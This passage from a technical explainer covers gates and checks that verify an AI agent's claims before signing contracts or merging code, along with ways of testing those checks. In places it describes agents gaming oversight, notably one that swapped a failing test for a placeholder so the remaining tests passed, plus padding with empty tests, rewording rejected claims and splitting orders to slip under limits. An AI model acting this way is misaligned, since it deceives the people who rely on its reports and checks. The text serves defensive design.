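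The contested status ends when one claim loses its evidence, is replaced by a newer version, or is rejected by a person. It also ends if a person decides that the two claims don't conflict.

Showing the conflict makes it more likely that somebody will resolve it. A planner who knows that the partner may have left can call and ask, but if the system shows nothing, the planner may never learn that there was a partner to call. Showing the conflict also suits questions on which experts disagree, because withholding every disputed view would leave the agent with nothing to report.

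This policy works only if the reader weighs the warning properly. The earlier experiments with an "unverified" marker and a note about copied reports showed that models can drop such a warning or overreact to it. The design also has a gap that matters for a gate, because a contested status doesn't spread from a premise to the conclusions that rest on it. The system could accept a recommendation to sign even while the price behind it was contested. Giving each conclusion the lowest status among its premises, as suggested for claim records, would close that gap.

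Conflicts can also go unnoticed because the design compares claims only within the same subject area. It might never compare a price filed under "suppliers" with another filed under "budgets".

Withholding is better when an agent is about to do something consequential without a person checking first, such as sending a payment, signing a contract or opening access to data. Showing the conflict is better for research, planning and drafts, where a wrong figure does little harm and somebody will read the result. The two can also be combined. A gate can stop the agent from signing on the basis of either price, while the buyer who has to resolve the conflict sees both prices and their sources.

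### What to do about claim D

The gate should mark claim D as unusable for signing, with the reason "conflict: 41 or 46 euros on the same terms". The agent can still use the weaker claim that the unit price is at most 46 euros, since both records support it. If the company would sign at 46 euros, the conflict doesn't affect whether to sign, but the agent still doesn't know what amount to approve. If the company's limit is 45 euros, whether to sign could depend on which price is correct.

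The quickest remedy is for the agent to get new evidence by asking the supplier to confirm the price in writing. The company can then put the confirmed price in the contract. Once both sides have signed, that price binds the supplier, whatever the purchasing system lists. Somebody should also correct the system, or the same conflict will recur with the first invoice.

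## Blocking a decision that rests on an unusable claim

The checks give the purchasing agent a verdict on each of its five claims, but the agent could still ignore the verdicts and sign the contract. To prevent this, a program called a gate holds whatever the action requires, such as the password for the signing service, so the agent can sign only through the gate.

### How a gate decides

The agent sends the gate a proposed action with all its details, in this case signing draft 4 of the contract for 400,000 euros. The gate looks up which claims that type of action needs, finds their records and runs the checks. It then allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person, who must decide.

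```
gate(action):
    needs = policy.claims_needed_for(action)
    if needs is empty: return BLOCK, "no rule for this action"
    problems = []
    for each need in needs:
        claim = records.find(need)
        status, reason = run_checks(claim, need.standard)
        if status is not "supported":
            problems.add(need, reason)      # includes "no such claim"
        else if claim does not meet need.condition:
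            problems.add(need, "condition not met")
    if problems is empty: return ALLOW
    if a person may rule on every problem: return ESCALATE, problems
    return BLOCK, problems

if the gate crashes or runs out of time: BLOCK, "check not completed"
```

The company writes the policy in advance, because an agent that could choose which claims its action needed could leave out the awkward ones. For each claim, the policy sets a standard of evidence, such as a maximum age or a required number of source roots, and often a condition, such as "at least 90%". The gate lists every problem instead of stopping at the first, so the agent can see which repair to try first.

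The last line makes the gate fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action if a check breaks down. If it allowed the action instead, a broken check would leave no protection, and somebody who couldn't fake the evidence could try to crash the checker. Failing closed does stop the company from signing anything while its document store is down. Waiting is usually safe for a contract, but it may not be for an action that prevents harm, such as shutting down an overheating machine, so the policy should let that kind of action go ahead when a check breaks down.

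An approval covers only the action and the evidence that the gate checked. If the agent changes the amount, or a source changes before the agent signs, the gate has to decide again.

### Why a claim can be good enough for a draft

The standard of evidence depends on the action. Suppose the agent is drafting a budget that a colleague will review. It can use the 41-euro price from claim D, with a note that another record gives 46, because a wrong figure would cost the colleague only a few minutes. Paying for a month's 800 units is different, since the two prices lead to totals 4,000 euros apart. If each price is equally likely to be right, choosing one without asking has an expected cost of 2,000 euros, and a call to the supplier might cost 20. A check is worth making when

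p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of a check that would settle it. The price has the same p in both cases, but L is far larger for the payment.

Nobody can estimate these numbers for every action, so a company would normally sort actions into a few levels. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, do this for changes that agents make to software. Their program gives each module (a folder of code) a risk score:

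r = ½ × min(1, changes in the last 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that use it / 10).

A module that has 10 recent changes and is used by 4 other modules scores 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. The level depends on how many modules a change could affect and on the highest score among them.

| Level | Evidence the change needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passing tests on the changed modules |
| 1 | Passing tests on every module the change could affect |
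| 2 | Also an automatic scan for likely mistakes, a scan for exposed passwords, and a review by someone looking for faults |
| 3 | Also a person's approval |

Most changes need little evidence. FastAPI, a widely used web framework, has 195 modules. A change to any one of 149 of them would be at level 0, and changes to only 8 would require a person's approval. Tiwari and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and don't claim they are the best.

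### The verdict on the purchase

For a 400,000-euro contract, the company would set the standard high. On day 100, the gate returns four problems with four different reasons.

| Claim | Status and reason | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A. On-time delivery is 97% | Unusable: stale, a day 95 report gives 88% | The current figure |
| B. The safety certificate is valid | Unusable: unsupported, the page mentions only an application | An entry in the certification body's register |
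| C. The supplier is financially sound | Unusable: one source root, two required | A reference from the supplier's bank |
| D. The unit price is 41 euros | Unusable: conflict, 41 or 46 on the same terms | The supplier's written confirmation |
| E. The supplier has the monthly capacity the contract needs | Supported | – |

The gate blocks the signing. From the reasons, the agent can work out which repair each claim needs.

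Claim A is the easiest to repair, since the checker has already found the newer report. The agent replaces the 97% with a new claim that on-time delivery is 88%, and this claim passes the checks. The contract requires at least 90%, which 97% would have met but 88% doesn't. The gate therefore still blocks the signing, but the reason changes from "stale" to "condition not met". The old evidence left open whether the supplier was punctual enough, while the new evidence shows that it isn't, so repairing claims B, C and D won't get the contract signed. The agent should therefore repair claim A first, before it contacts the bank.

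If the day 95 report had given 92%, the agent would have gone on to the other three repairs. The gate would then have had to rerun every check, including those on claim E. If the bank had taken until day 103 to reply, the inspection report behind claim E would have been 13 days old, over the ten-day limit calculated earlier.

### A gate for software changes

Assay also includes a gate, which decides whether a change may be merged into the shared code. When an agent makes a claim such as "the tests pass", Assay records the command that ran, whether it succeeded and how many tests it covered. It also stores a hash of the module and everything the module depends on. If any of that code changes, the hash no longer matches and the claim is stale.

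To see what the hash should cover, Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to random sets of four modules in five public projects. A hash of the whole project made every claim stale after any edit. A hash of only the module itself missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. Assay's hash missed none of those claims and made between 8% and 82% of all claims stale, depending on the project. This comparison assumes that the program knows every dependency, but they acknowledge that the program overlooks some.

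For each piece of evidence that a change needs, the gate finds the best available claim and gives it one of eight statuses.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ok | Current, accepted by an independent reviewer, and plausible |
| weak | Accepted, but the evidence looks implausible |
| unreviewed | No independent reviewer has accepted it |
| stale | The code, or something it depends on, has changed |
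| escalated | A person has to rule on it |
| failed | The command reported an error |
| refuted | A reviewer has rejected it for good |
| missing | Nobody has made the claim |

The change goes through only if every status is "ok" and every signature in the log is valid. The gate doesn't use a language model. An agent can't approve its own claim, and after a reviewer has objected three times, only a person can resolve the dispute.

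In 12 scripted scenarios, the gate allowed the 3 honest changes and blocked the 9 that lacked proper evidence or involved cheating. In one scenario, an agent broke the code, substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the mistake, and ran the remaining tests, which passed. A careless reviewer accepted the result. The gate still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before and no person had approved the drop.

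The gate counts tests without identifying them, so an agent could presumably pass this check by adding as many empty tests as it deleted. Tiwari and colleagues wrote both the cheats and the checks, and recommend that outsiders attack the system. They also point out that the gate doesn't check whether the evidence is sufficient, because a reviewer can accept tests that are too easy.

### When a claim needs several pieces of evidence

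Some claims need several pieces of evidence together, and others can rest on any one of several. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for both cases, in a system that helps write research papers. The system links each assertion, a passage in the draft, to one or more claims. It releases the draft only if every assertion is admissible, which requires all the claims linked to that assertion to be "supported" or "verified". A linked claim that is unsupported, contested or stale blocks the draft.

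To work out whether a claim still has support, the program needs to know which sets of evidence would be sufficient. An item of evidence is live if nobody has rejected or replaced it, or anything it was derived from. A claim c is live if

(every item in at least one sufficient set for c is live) and (every item that c always requires is live).

For claim C, the company might accept either the press release with a bank reference, or the audited accounts with a clean entry in the insolvency register. Either way, it would also require proof that both documents concern the same company. If the bank withdraws its reference, the agent can use claim C only if it has both the accounts and the register entry. With only a plain list of supporting documents, the claim would still count as supported by the press release alone.

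A language model can propose changes to these records, but it can't override a failed check. "Verified" means only that the files match their hashes, the program that produced the result ran successfully, or a checker reproduced the result, and that none of the checks that ran failed. Kumar and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether an experiment supports the conclusion.

### Passing a verdict to another organisation

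A company may want to rely on someone else's checks. Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, proposes a signed receipt for this purpose. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's work, the IETF hasn't adopted it, and this version expires on 4 April 2027.

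Each receipt reports one of four states for a claim.

| State | Meaning | Example from the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| verified | The evidence supports the claim | Claim E |
| contradicted | The evidence is inconsistent with the claim | Claim A, once the checker has the day 95 report |
| indeterminate | The check ran but didn't settle the question | Claim B, where the page doesn't answer it, and claim D, where the sources diverge |
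| not_evaluated | Nobody has checked the claim | Any claim before the checks |

The receipt also gives a confidence score and the result of an adversarial test of the claim. The agent may act only if the state is "verified", the score reaches a published threshold and the claim has passed the adversarial test. Otherwise, or if the receipt is missing, expired or wrongly signed, the agent must halt. The receipt includes a hash of the decision rules, so the recipient can repeat the last step without trusting the sender's program.

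Krausz also requires a halt when the checking program itself has failed, whatever state it reports. The published decision table predates this requirement and doesn't include it, so implementing the requirement will take a new version of the table.

Claim C could get through, because all three articles support it. A sender may report how independent its sources are, but Krausz deliberately doesn't specify how to determine this, and the decision table doesn't use the result. The company would have to add its own rule about source roots.

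A valid receipt proves that the sender applied the published rules, but the verdict may still be wrong. In May 2026, one verifier built for this format scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a public dataset of real-world claims. The recipient also can't detect an omission, as with an agent's own log, so a sender that left out the day 95 report could issue a valid receipt for claim A.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

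All three designs use fixed rules for the last step. It would be simpler to show a model the evidence and ask whether the action should go ahead. In September 2026, *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu) compared fixed rules with other kinds of check on small computer networks in which each agent could change only one router.

When the agents finish a job, a program collects readings from the routers, and a gate checks whether they show that the network works as intended. Each reading is labeled with the router and command that produced it and the value of a counter that goes up whenever an agent changes the network. If the counter has gone up since a reading was taken, the reading is stale.

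Zhang and colleagues replayed three successful jobs three times under each of five conditions, which gave nine sets of readings per condition. The table shows how many of the nine each method accepted.

| Readings | Did the network work? | Check of the content only | Gate with fixed rules | Gate plus a verifier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and current | Yes | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
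| Substituted record | Yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Taken before a fault | No | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Taken after the fault | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The content-only check accepted all 27 sets of wrong-source, substituted or stale readings, while the gate rejected them all. Adding a language model as a verifier made no difference. In 18 of the 27 cases the network worked, so the gate blocked a true claim because the evidence didn't establish it. In the other nine, the network was broken, and the content-only check would have accepted it as finished.

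The content-only check ignored where and when the readings came from, so it was bound to miss these defects. In a fairer test of models, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark sets of readings with visible defects, such as a reading that a later one contradicted or a summary presented as raw output. Both models accepted all 24 altered sets. The gate also passed all 24, because its rules didn't cover these defects. A small program with rules for exactly the four kinds of defect in this test caught every one. Larger models might have done better, but a rule is safer when a developer can define a defect this precisely.

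Models also don't reliably follow labels that tell them which sources to trust. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* tested this in July 2026 with 450 tasks and five open models. It added a statement supporting either the correct action or a competing one, and changed only whether that statement was labelled as trusted or untrusted.

Switching the label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement, compared with 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. When the label on a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of all choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The label therefore had some effect on the models' choices, but not a consistent one.

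A written policy about which sources may settle a question reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5% when models were given an untrusted competing statement. Most of the gain came from one model, Mistral, which improved by 18.1 percentage points. The models may have made some of the remaining errors anyway. Because the tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, these rates don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Newer models may also follow such a policy better.

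One case from the audit shows why a gate should block the action as well as the claim. A user had authorised two bags on a flight, but an old preference in the context was for four. The model chose two. When the researchers removed the authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it chose two again. If a program only deletes an unusable claim from the agent's context, the agent may rely on something worse instead.

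### What fixed rules get wrong

Fixed rules can't judge what a text means, so a model or a person has to do that before the gate can act. If a model wrongly marks claim B as supported, the gate will let it through. But the gate still limits the model to narrow questions and keeps it from waiving the other requirements.

A gate also checks only the requirements someone has listed. If nobody has listed "the supplier is not under sanctions" as a requirement for signing, the gate will approve a contract with a sanctioned supplier. Zhang and colleagues mention the same limitation in their system.

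Even a small share of missing links between records can leave many unusable claims unblocked. In simulated research projects, Kumar and colleagues deleted 5% of the links between evidence and the claims that rested on it. When they then withdrew some of the evidence, 17.2% of the assertions that should have been blocked stayed admissible. With 10% of the links missing, 24.2% did. A claim often depends on several links, and losing one can hide a problem. If a claim needs four links and each has a 5% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. False links were also harmful because they made claims appear to have other support.

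Incomplete records can also lead a gate to block sound decisions. Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 network jobs, of which 32 had succeeded. A checker given only the agents' commands and their immediate results rejected all 45, because a router can accept a command without the network ending up as intended. With equally strict rules, a gate that also collected readings taken after the changes made the right decision every time.

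Some rules reject usable information even when the records are complete. Kumar and colleagues tested a rule that rejects everything downstream of a withdrawn item. It wrongly rejected 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient set of evidence, or 7% of all claims that were still justified. Zhang and colleagues' system treats every reading as stale after any change to the network, including readings that the change couldn't have affected.

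It is sensible to use fixed rules to check sources, dates, versions, calculations and source roots, and a model for questions of meaning. The model should be able to add a reason for blocking but not remove one. In Zhang and colleagues' gate, the verifier's approval is necessary but can't outweigh a failed rule. Every extra check will sometimes block a good action. For a consequential decision, this is usually worth accepting because the company can repair a mistaken block more easily than a mistaken contract.

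### What to do after a block

The agent can retrieve better evidence, narrow the action, ask a person or abstain. Retrieving evidence is usually the best first step when the reason points to a particular record, such as the register entry for claim B.

The gate should limit how many times an agent can resubmit a rejected claim, and require new evidence each time. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad claims and its mistakes are unrelated, an agent that rewords a rejected bad claim ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one version accepted.

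Zhang and colleagues allow one round of repairs, to keep agents from making repeated and possibly harmful changes. They introduced three different faults, three times each. All nine jobs failed without repairs and succeeded with one round. But the agents sent commands to all three routers, although only one was faulty each time. A gate should therefore check a repair as it would any other action. Evidence collected before the repair is out of date afterwards, so the program has to collect it again.

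Narrowing the action means choosing one that depends on fewer or weaker claims. The agent could draft the contract without signing it, or propose a small trial order that the company can afford to lose. The policy should add up related orders to prevent the agent from splitting the contract into ten small ones to stay below a limit.

A person can help if they have information or authority that the agent lacks. They should receive the proposed action, each problem with the claims behind it, and the evidence on both sides. If they see only "Approve this contract?", they may click yes without checking those claims.

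If none of this works, the agent should leave the contract unsigned and report that it couldn't establish the claims. It should not record the supplier as uncertified or insolvent.

### Recording an override

Sometimes a person will allow an action that the gate has blocked. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets out what the record of such a decision should contain. The record should let a later reader explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it as far as possible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and argues that leaving any question unanswered makes at least one use impossible.

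Suppose the register confirms the supplier's certificate and the supplier confirms the price of 41 euros per unit. The company decides to place a trial order of 500 units for 20,500 euros, with no delivery requirement. The gate still blocks the order because claim C has only one source root. The purchasing director overrides the block, since the company will pay only after delivery.

| Question | Answer in the override record |
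|---|---|
| What did somebody claim, and who? | The purchasing agent claimed that the supplier is financially sound |
| Why was this not already settled? | The three articles share one press release, and the policy requires two source roots |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The press release, the articles and the payment terms, with their versions |
| Who decided? | The purchasing director, by name |
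| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The director may waive the second source for orders under 25,000 euros that the company pays for after delivery, and this order qualifies |
| What is the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Claim C is acceptable for this order only, until day 120 |
| What does the decision not establish? | That the supplier is sound, or that the company may sign the larger contract |
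| What must stay true? | Payment still follows delivery, and nobody has reported an insolvency |
| Can somebody repeat the decision? | The amount and the number of roots, yes; the director's view of the risk, no |
| How can somebody challenge it? | By writing to the finance department with evidence that the terms or the supplier's position have changed |

The person who decides should make the record at the time of the decision, because readers can't easily tell a later explanation from an excuse. The gate can fill in the evidence, the versions and the time, and hold the order until the director has answered the rest.

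Filling in every field doesn't make a record useful. Brandes found that a record with blanks in all 19 fields that answer the questions still passed his format's basic validation. He also examined 25 published statements from online platforms explaining why they had restricted content or accounts. None explained how to challenge the decision, but the public database has no field for this, so the affected users may have received that information separately. One statement had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so the sample provides examples but doesn't reliably measure how common the problem is.

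An override record can also be false. Brandes altered an invented record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and the altered record passed all four of his automatic checks. The gate's log can serve as the second record here. If the director's record listed two source roots, for example, the log would show that the gate had found only one.

The override shouldn't change claim C's status. The claim should remain "unusable: one source root, two required", with a link to the exception for the trial order. Otherwise the agent that prepares the next contract may find claim C marked as supported and treat the director's exception as evidence that the supplier is sound.

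## Testing the checks and finding where they fail

The gate correctly blocked the supplier contract, but one correct result doesn't show how often it would let a bad claim through or stop a sound purchase. To measure that, a developer needs many test decisions with known correct outcomes.

### Planting one defect at a time

The developer starts with a decision that the gate should allow. For the purchasing agent, this could be a contract with a supplier whose day 60 report shows 92% on-time delivery, whose certificate appears in the official register, and whose finances, price and capacity are all well supported by evidence. The developer then copies the case and plants one defect in the copy. With two defects, the gate could miss one and still block the contract because of the other.

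Each faulty case also needs a matching clean case with a similar but harmless change. Otherwise a gate that blocked every contract with a newer report or a second price would get a perfect score.

| Defect | Faulty case | Matching clean case |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | The register entry reads "application received" | It reads "certificate valid, renewal application received" |
| Stale claim | A day 95 report gives 88% | A day 95 report gives 93% |
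| Conflict | The purchasing system lists 46 euros instead of 41 on the same terms | It lists 46 euros including delivery, which costs five |
| Duplicated sources | The second source on the supplier's finances rewrites the first | The second source is a bank reference with similar wording |

*An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) uses clean cases of this kind to test whether an agent can tell a faulty validation program from unusual data. Some of its 15 unaltered batches look like the faulty ones, for example because they contain structures that genuinely lack hydrogen atoms.

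An agent can also fail a clean case through its own mistake, so *SSCBench* (2026) plants a fault only where the same agent has already solved the clean version of the task. *AgentGuardian* (2026), which tests access rules for agents, counts harmless requests that the rules reject separately from those the model itself gets wrong.

For every case, the developer should record whether the checks missed the defect, whether they blocked any sound claims, what the gate decided, how long it took and what it cost. The gate can reach the right decision by mistake. For example, it would block a bad contract if it missed the stale delivery figure but wrongly rejected the certificate. The developer should base these results on what happened, such as whether the agent signed, and not only on the checker's log. A logged "PASS" is itself a claim that needs checking, as Lei and Lei found when they re-checked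 announced repairs.

### Defects that are too easy to find

Planting a defect in test data can leave other signs that reveal it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its own test data. Recorded agent runs were edited so that a step relied on an outdated version of a file or lost evidence it needed. The edits broke a pattern that held in every clean run, and a simple rule that checked only for that pattern found the faults perfectly. In another dataset, which listed each agent's permissions, the one the task needed always came first. A rule that used only the order of the list found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm.

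They now require a planted fault to meet five conditions. It must match a documented kind of failure, no simple rule may detect the edit, and faulty and clean runs must otherwise look alike. The correct label must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Neither of their two sets of planted faults has met all five conditions, so they don't count the scores on either set as evidence.

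Zhao and colleagues also warn against using the same model both to label the cases and to check them, because it would be grading its own answers.

### What clean cases reveal

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron, their program for checking an agent's work, on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. They scored it by subtracting the share of clean runs it flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. The table compares Sauron with three other programs, one in two versions.

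| Program | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference, in points | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 95 | $0.21 | 30 s |
| Gandalf, with the agent's log | 74% | 7% | 67 | $0.99 | 66 s |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 36 | $0.07 | 53 s |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 9 | $0.67 | 140 s |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 8 | $0.24 | 16 s |

Agent-as-a-Judge would rank second if only faulty runs counted, but it also flagged 42% of the clean runs. A company that used it as a gate would stop a large share of its sound decisions. The averages also obscure poor results on particular faults. When the fault was an action that silently failed to change anything, Gandalf with the log flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

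*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, July 2026) evaluates Leni, a business analyst agent in commercial use, made by the company Dastidar runs. One test contains 100 questions that each rest on something made up, such as an invented method, and the agent should reject the premise. Leni rejected 98 with one underlying model and 97 with another. The test includes no questions with valid premises, so a program that rejected every question would score 100.

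Dastidar is aware of the problem, but the paper is inconsistent about whether he measured it. In one passage, he writes that nobody has run a control with valid questions, so the rate of wrong rejections is unknown. Elsewhere he reports such a control, in which Leni answered 100 difficult but legitimate questions and rejected none, which gives an upper limit of about 3.6% on that rate. He inferred that there were no rejections from the answers' scores, since a rejection would have scored close to zero. The valid questions weren't written to resemble the invented ones, so the control doesn't show how Leni treats a real method that sounds made up. Dastidar lists a test with valid questions that resemble the invented ones as still to do.

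Leni's spreadsheet test includes both correct and incorrect work, so it can measure both false alarms and missed errors. A small model checked the results of 397 tasks. It flagged none of the 357 correct results, but only 8 of the 40 that contained errors. Reporting only the lack of false alarms would leave out that the checker missed 80% of the incorrect results.

A checker can get a perfect result on a small test and still have a high error rate. If it wrongly blocks none of n clean claims, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of wrongly blocking clean claims is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean claims with none blocked. The 24-case test of typed provenance included five clean claims.

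Figures from live use can't replace labelled cases. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) records how often its checks allow and block requests, but points out that these figures are not error rates. A block rate of 5% could mean every block was right or every block was wrong. To measure the error rates, someone has to review a sample of both the blocked and the allowed requests.

### How errors combine

Suppose a decision needs five sound claims, and the checks wrongly block each of them 4% of the time. The chance that at least one wrong block stops the decision is

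1 − 0.96⁵ = 0.185,

so about 18% of sound decisions stop. Missed defects combine differently, because catching one bad claim is enough to block the decision. If a decision rests on two bad claims and the checks miss each one 10% of the time, both pass in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases.

Both figures assume that the errors are independent. If all five wrong blocks had the same cause, such as a document store that stops supplying dates, they would happen together and stop only 4% of sound decisions. For missed defects, a shared cause raises the chance that both bad claims pass. If the two misses have a correlation of ρ, that chance is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which is 4.6% at a correlation of 0.4 and 10% if the checks always miss both or neither.

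Checks that share a model or a source are likely to make related errors. An entailment model that misreads tables can misread them for every claim, and two claims drawn from one faulty inspection report will both look sound. In Leni's spreadsheet test, checking by the small model led to 6 repaired tasks, while checking by the model that had written the spreadsheets led to 2. Each figure comes from a single run, and the small model had special training, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the checker's independence. A developer can measure the overlap by planting two defects in some cases and seeing how much more often both get through than the separate miss rates predict.

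The error rates also determine how many of the gate's blocks are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed decisions each rest on one bad claim, and the other 950 are sound. With the error rates above, the gate stops about 46 of the bad decisions and 175 of the sound ones, so 79% of its blocks are mistakes. If a person spends 20 minutes on each mistaken block, they will spend 58 hours in total. If the rate of wrong blocks fell to 1% per claim, about half of the gate's blocks would be mistakes.

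A false alarm can do more damage when the checker sends work back for repair, because the repair may break something that was correct. Dastidar gives the share of steps that are right after checking as

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

where p is the share that were right before, f is the false-alarm rate, b is the chance that an unneeded repair breaks correct work, c is the share of errors the checker catches, and r is the share of those that it repairs. In the spreadsheet test, c was 0.20 and r was 0.75, which raised the share of correct tasks by 1.5 percentage points. If the checker had also flagged 5% of the correct tasks and half of those repairs had broken something, the loss would have been 2.2 points, and the company would have been better off without it.

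### Removing evidence to test the verdict

A check may also return a correct verdict by repeating a stored note. Suppose the record for claim C contains the note "two independent sources", and a tester deletes the list of source roots. The check can no longer establish that the sources are independent, so it should return "undetermined". If it still returns "supported", it's relying on the note.

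Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, run this kind of test on records from a simulated hotel market in which AI agents buy and sell. They count a set of evidence E as sufficient for a claim c if any two possible histories, τ₁ and τ₂, that leave the same evidence also give the claim the same value:

E(τ₁) = E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

For example, a conversation between buyer and seller isn't enough to support a claim about the seller's profit, because two sales could have identical conversations and prices but different costs.

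Zhu and Chang's program checks 12 claims, eight about single transactions and four about the experiment as a whole. The evidence comes in 13 groups of fields, and they removed one group at a time. Each removal left at least one claim undetermined. Without the cost data, the program could no longer determine the seller's profit but could still work out the buyer's gain.

They also compared different kinds of record.

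| Record kept | Claims it determines |
|---|---|
| Final figures only | 0 of 12 |
| Final figures and the conversation | 0 of 12 |
| An ordinary signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| A full transaction record, including the buyer's private values | 6 of 12 |
| The full record plus the plan and rules of the experiment | 12 of 12 |

The program gave the expected result for all 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on 8 harmless changes, such as extra spaces or a different order of fields. By the calculation above, no false alarms in 8 changes is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 30%. Zhu and Chang present these results as a test of whether the program follows its specification, not as an estimate of how well it would perform elsewhere.

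In a separate run, they registered 30 transactions before any took place. When they later withheld one final record, the program reported that it couldn't confirm the set was complete, although the other 29 records were intact. It could do this only because it had a list of the expected transactions. Keeping the records added 0.021% to the time the model took and used 9.9 kilobytes per transaction.

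These results all come from one simulated market with faults that Zhu and Chang designed, and one operator held all the keys meant to keep the roles separate. Removing fields tests the program against a table of dependencies that Zhu and Chang wrote, so it can't reveal a dependency missing from the table. A false but consistent buyer profile would also pass. The specification may also be hard to follow. After a planned test failed, Zhu and Chang had a language model use the specification to predict the verdicts on the 11 faults, and only 3 predictions matched the program's verdicts.

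### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign to look for | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing metadata | Many blocks with the same reason, all from one source | Delete a date or label from a sound record |
| False metadata | Labels that don't match the document when somebody opens it | Change a label and leave the document alone |
| Unrecorded dependency | A source changes and no claim changes status | Change a source and list the claims that should react |
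| Claim left out of the action's list | An action goes wrong although every listed claim was sound | Make an important but unlisted condition false |
| Authentic source that is wrong | Claims pass every check, but later results contradict them | Measure a sample again |
| Reviewers who approve everything | Nearly every exception approved, often within seconds | Add exceptions that they should refuse |

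Missing metadata often causes checks to block actions they should allow. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 runs in which its checks raised a false alarm. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary text, but the check read only a structured list.

In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong labels affect the search for relevant memories. They used 3,767 questions about stored memories. Each memory was labelled with its owner, whether the agent may use it, and whether it is still current. They damaged between 2% and 50% of one kind of label at a time and checked whether the search became worse than a reference search.

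| Damage to the labels | Highest rate without measured harm | Lowest rate with measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Owner missing, swapped or wrongly rejected | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong owner accepted | 50% | None found |
| Permission wrongly denied | 0% | 2% |
| Permission wrongly granted, or missing | 30% | 40% |
| Current memory marked as outdated | 0% | 2% |
| Outdated memory marked as current, or status missing | 50% | None found |

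Even at the lowest error rate tested, wrongly marking memories as forbidden or outdated did harm, because the search then lost memories it needed. The owner labels may look more robust than they are, because Wang and colleagues compared them with a search that ignored owners. They compared the other labels with a search that used correct owner labels, which is harder to match.

They warn that these rates aren't safety limits. Accepting memories from the wrong owner never made the search worse than the reference, but 16.7% of the content it exposed belonged to somebody else. For a gate, exposing such content could be far worse than losing a useful record. The permission labels are also doubtful, because two human annotators agreed on them only slightly more often than chance would predict.

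Language models did poorly at identifying from the text alone which memories should not be used. When they were allowed to reject at most 1% of the memories a question needed, GPT-5.6 Sol found no violations, and no setting of Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed within the limit. The test had only 72 cases, but it suggests that developers can't rely on a model to fill in missing labels.

### When the list of conditions is incomplete

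Unrecorded dependencies and missing claims are harder to find, because the gate has no entry for them. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested three guards that check a database just before an agent changes it. The epoch guard blocks the action if anything in the database has changed since the agent read it. The version guard blocks it if the particular record has changed. The predicate guard blocks it only if a listed condition, such as "approval is valid", no longer holds.

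| Test | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes that led to a block | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Harmful changes covered by the listed conditions that got through | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra hazards outside the listed conditions that got through | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The predicate guard made no errors when its list of conditions was complete. It let through all five extra hazards, such as an expired approval, because nobody had listed them. The other two guards stopped three of the five because the record had changed. All three guards missed the other two, where the relevant fact was stored in a different table. For a consequential decision, a company could use the predicate guard and also have a person review any change to the record that the conditions don't explain.

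The 80% depends on the mix of changes in the test, so it won't apply to other databases. In a busier simulation, the version guard's wrong blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. A developer should therefore measure wrong blocks on the company's own records.

All three guards took well under a millisecond, so they add almost no delay. Reading documents with a language model costs far more. When Sanayei and colleagues stopped Sauron from checking individual claims, the cost fell by 40%.

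The reason given for a block also affects what the agent does next. Agents that were told only that a version had changed tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of blocks, compared with 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and shown the current value. The agents ran on small open models, so agents on larger models may behave differently.

### Wrong sources and tired reviewers

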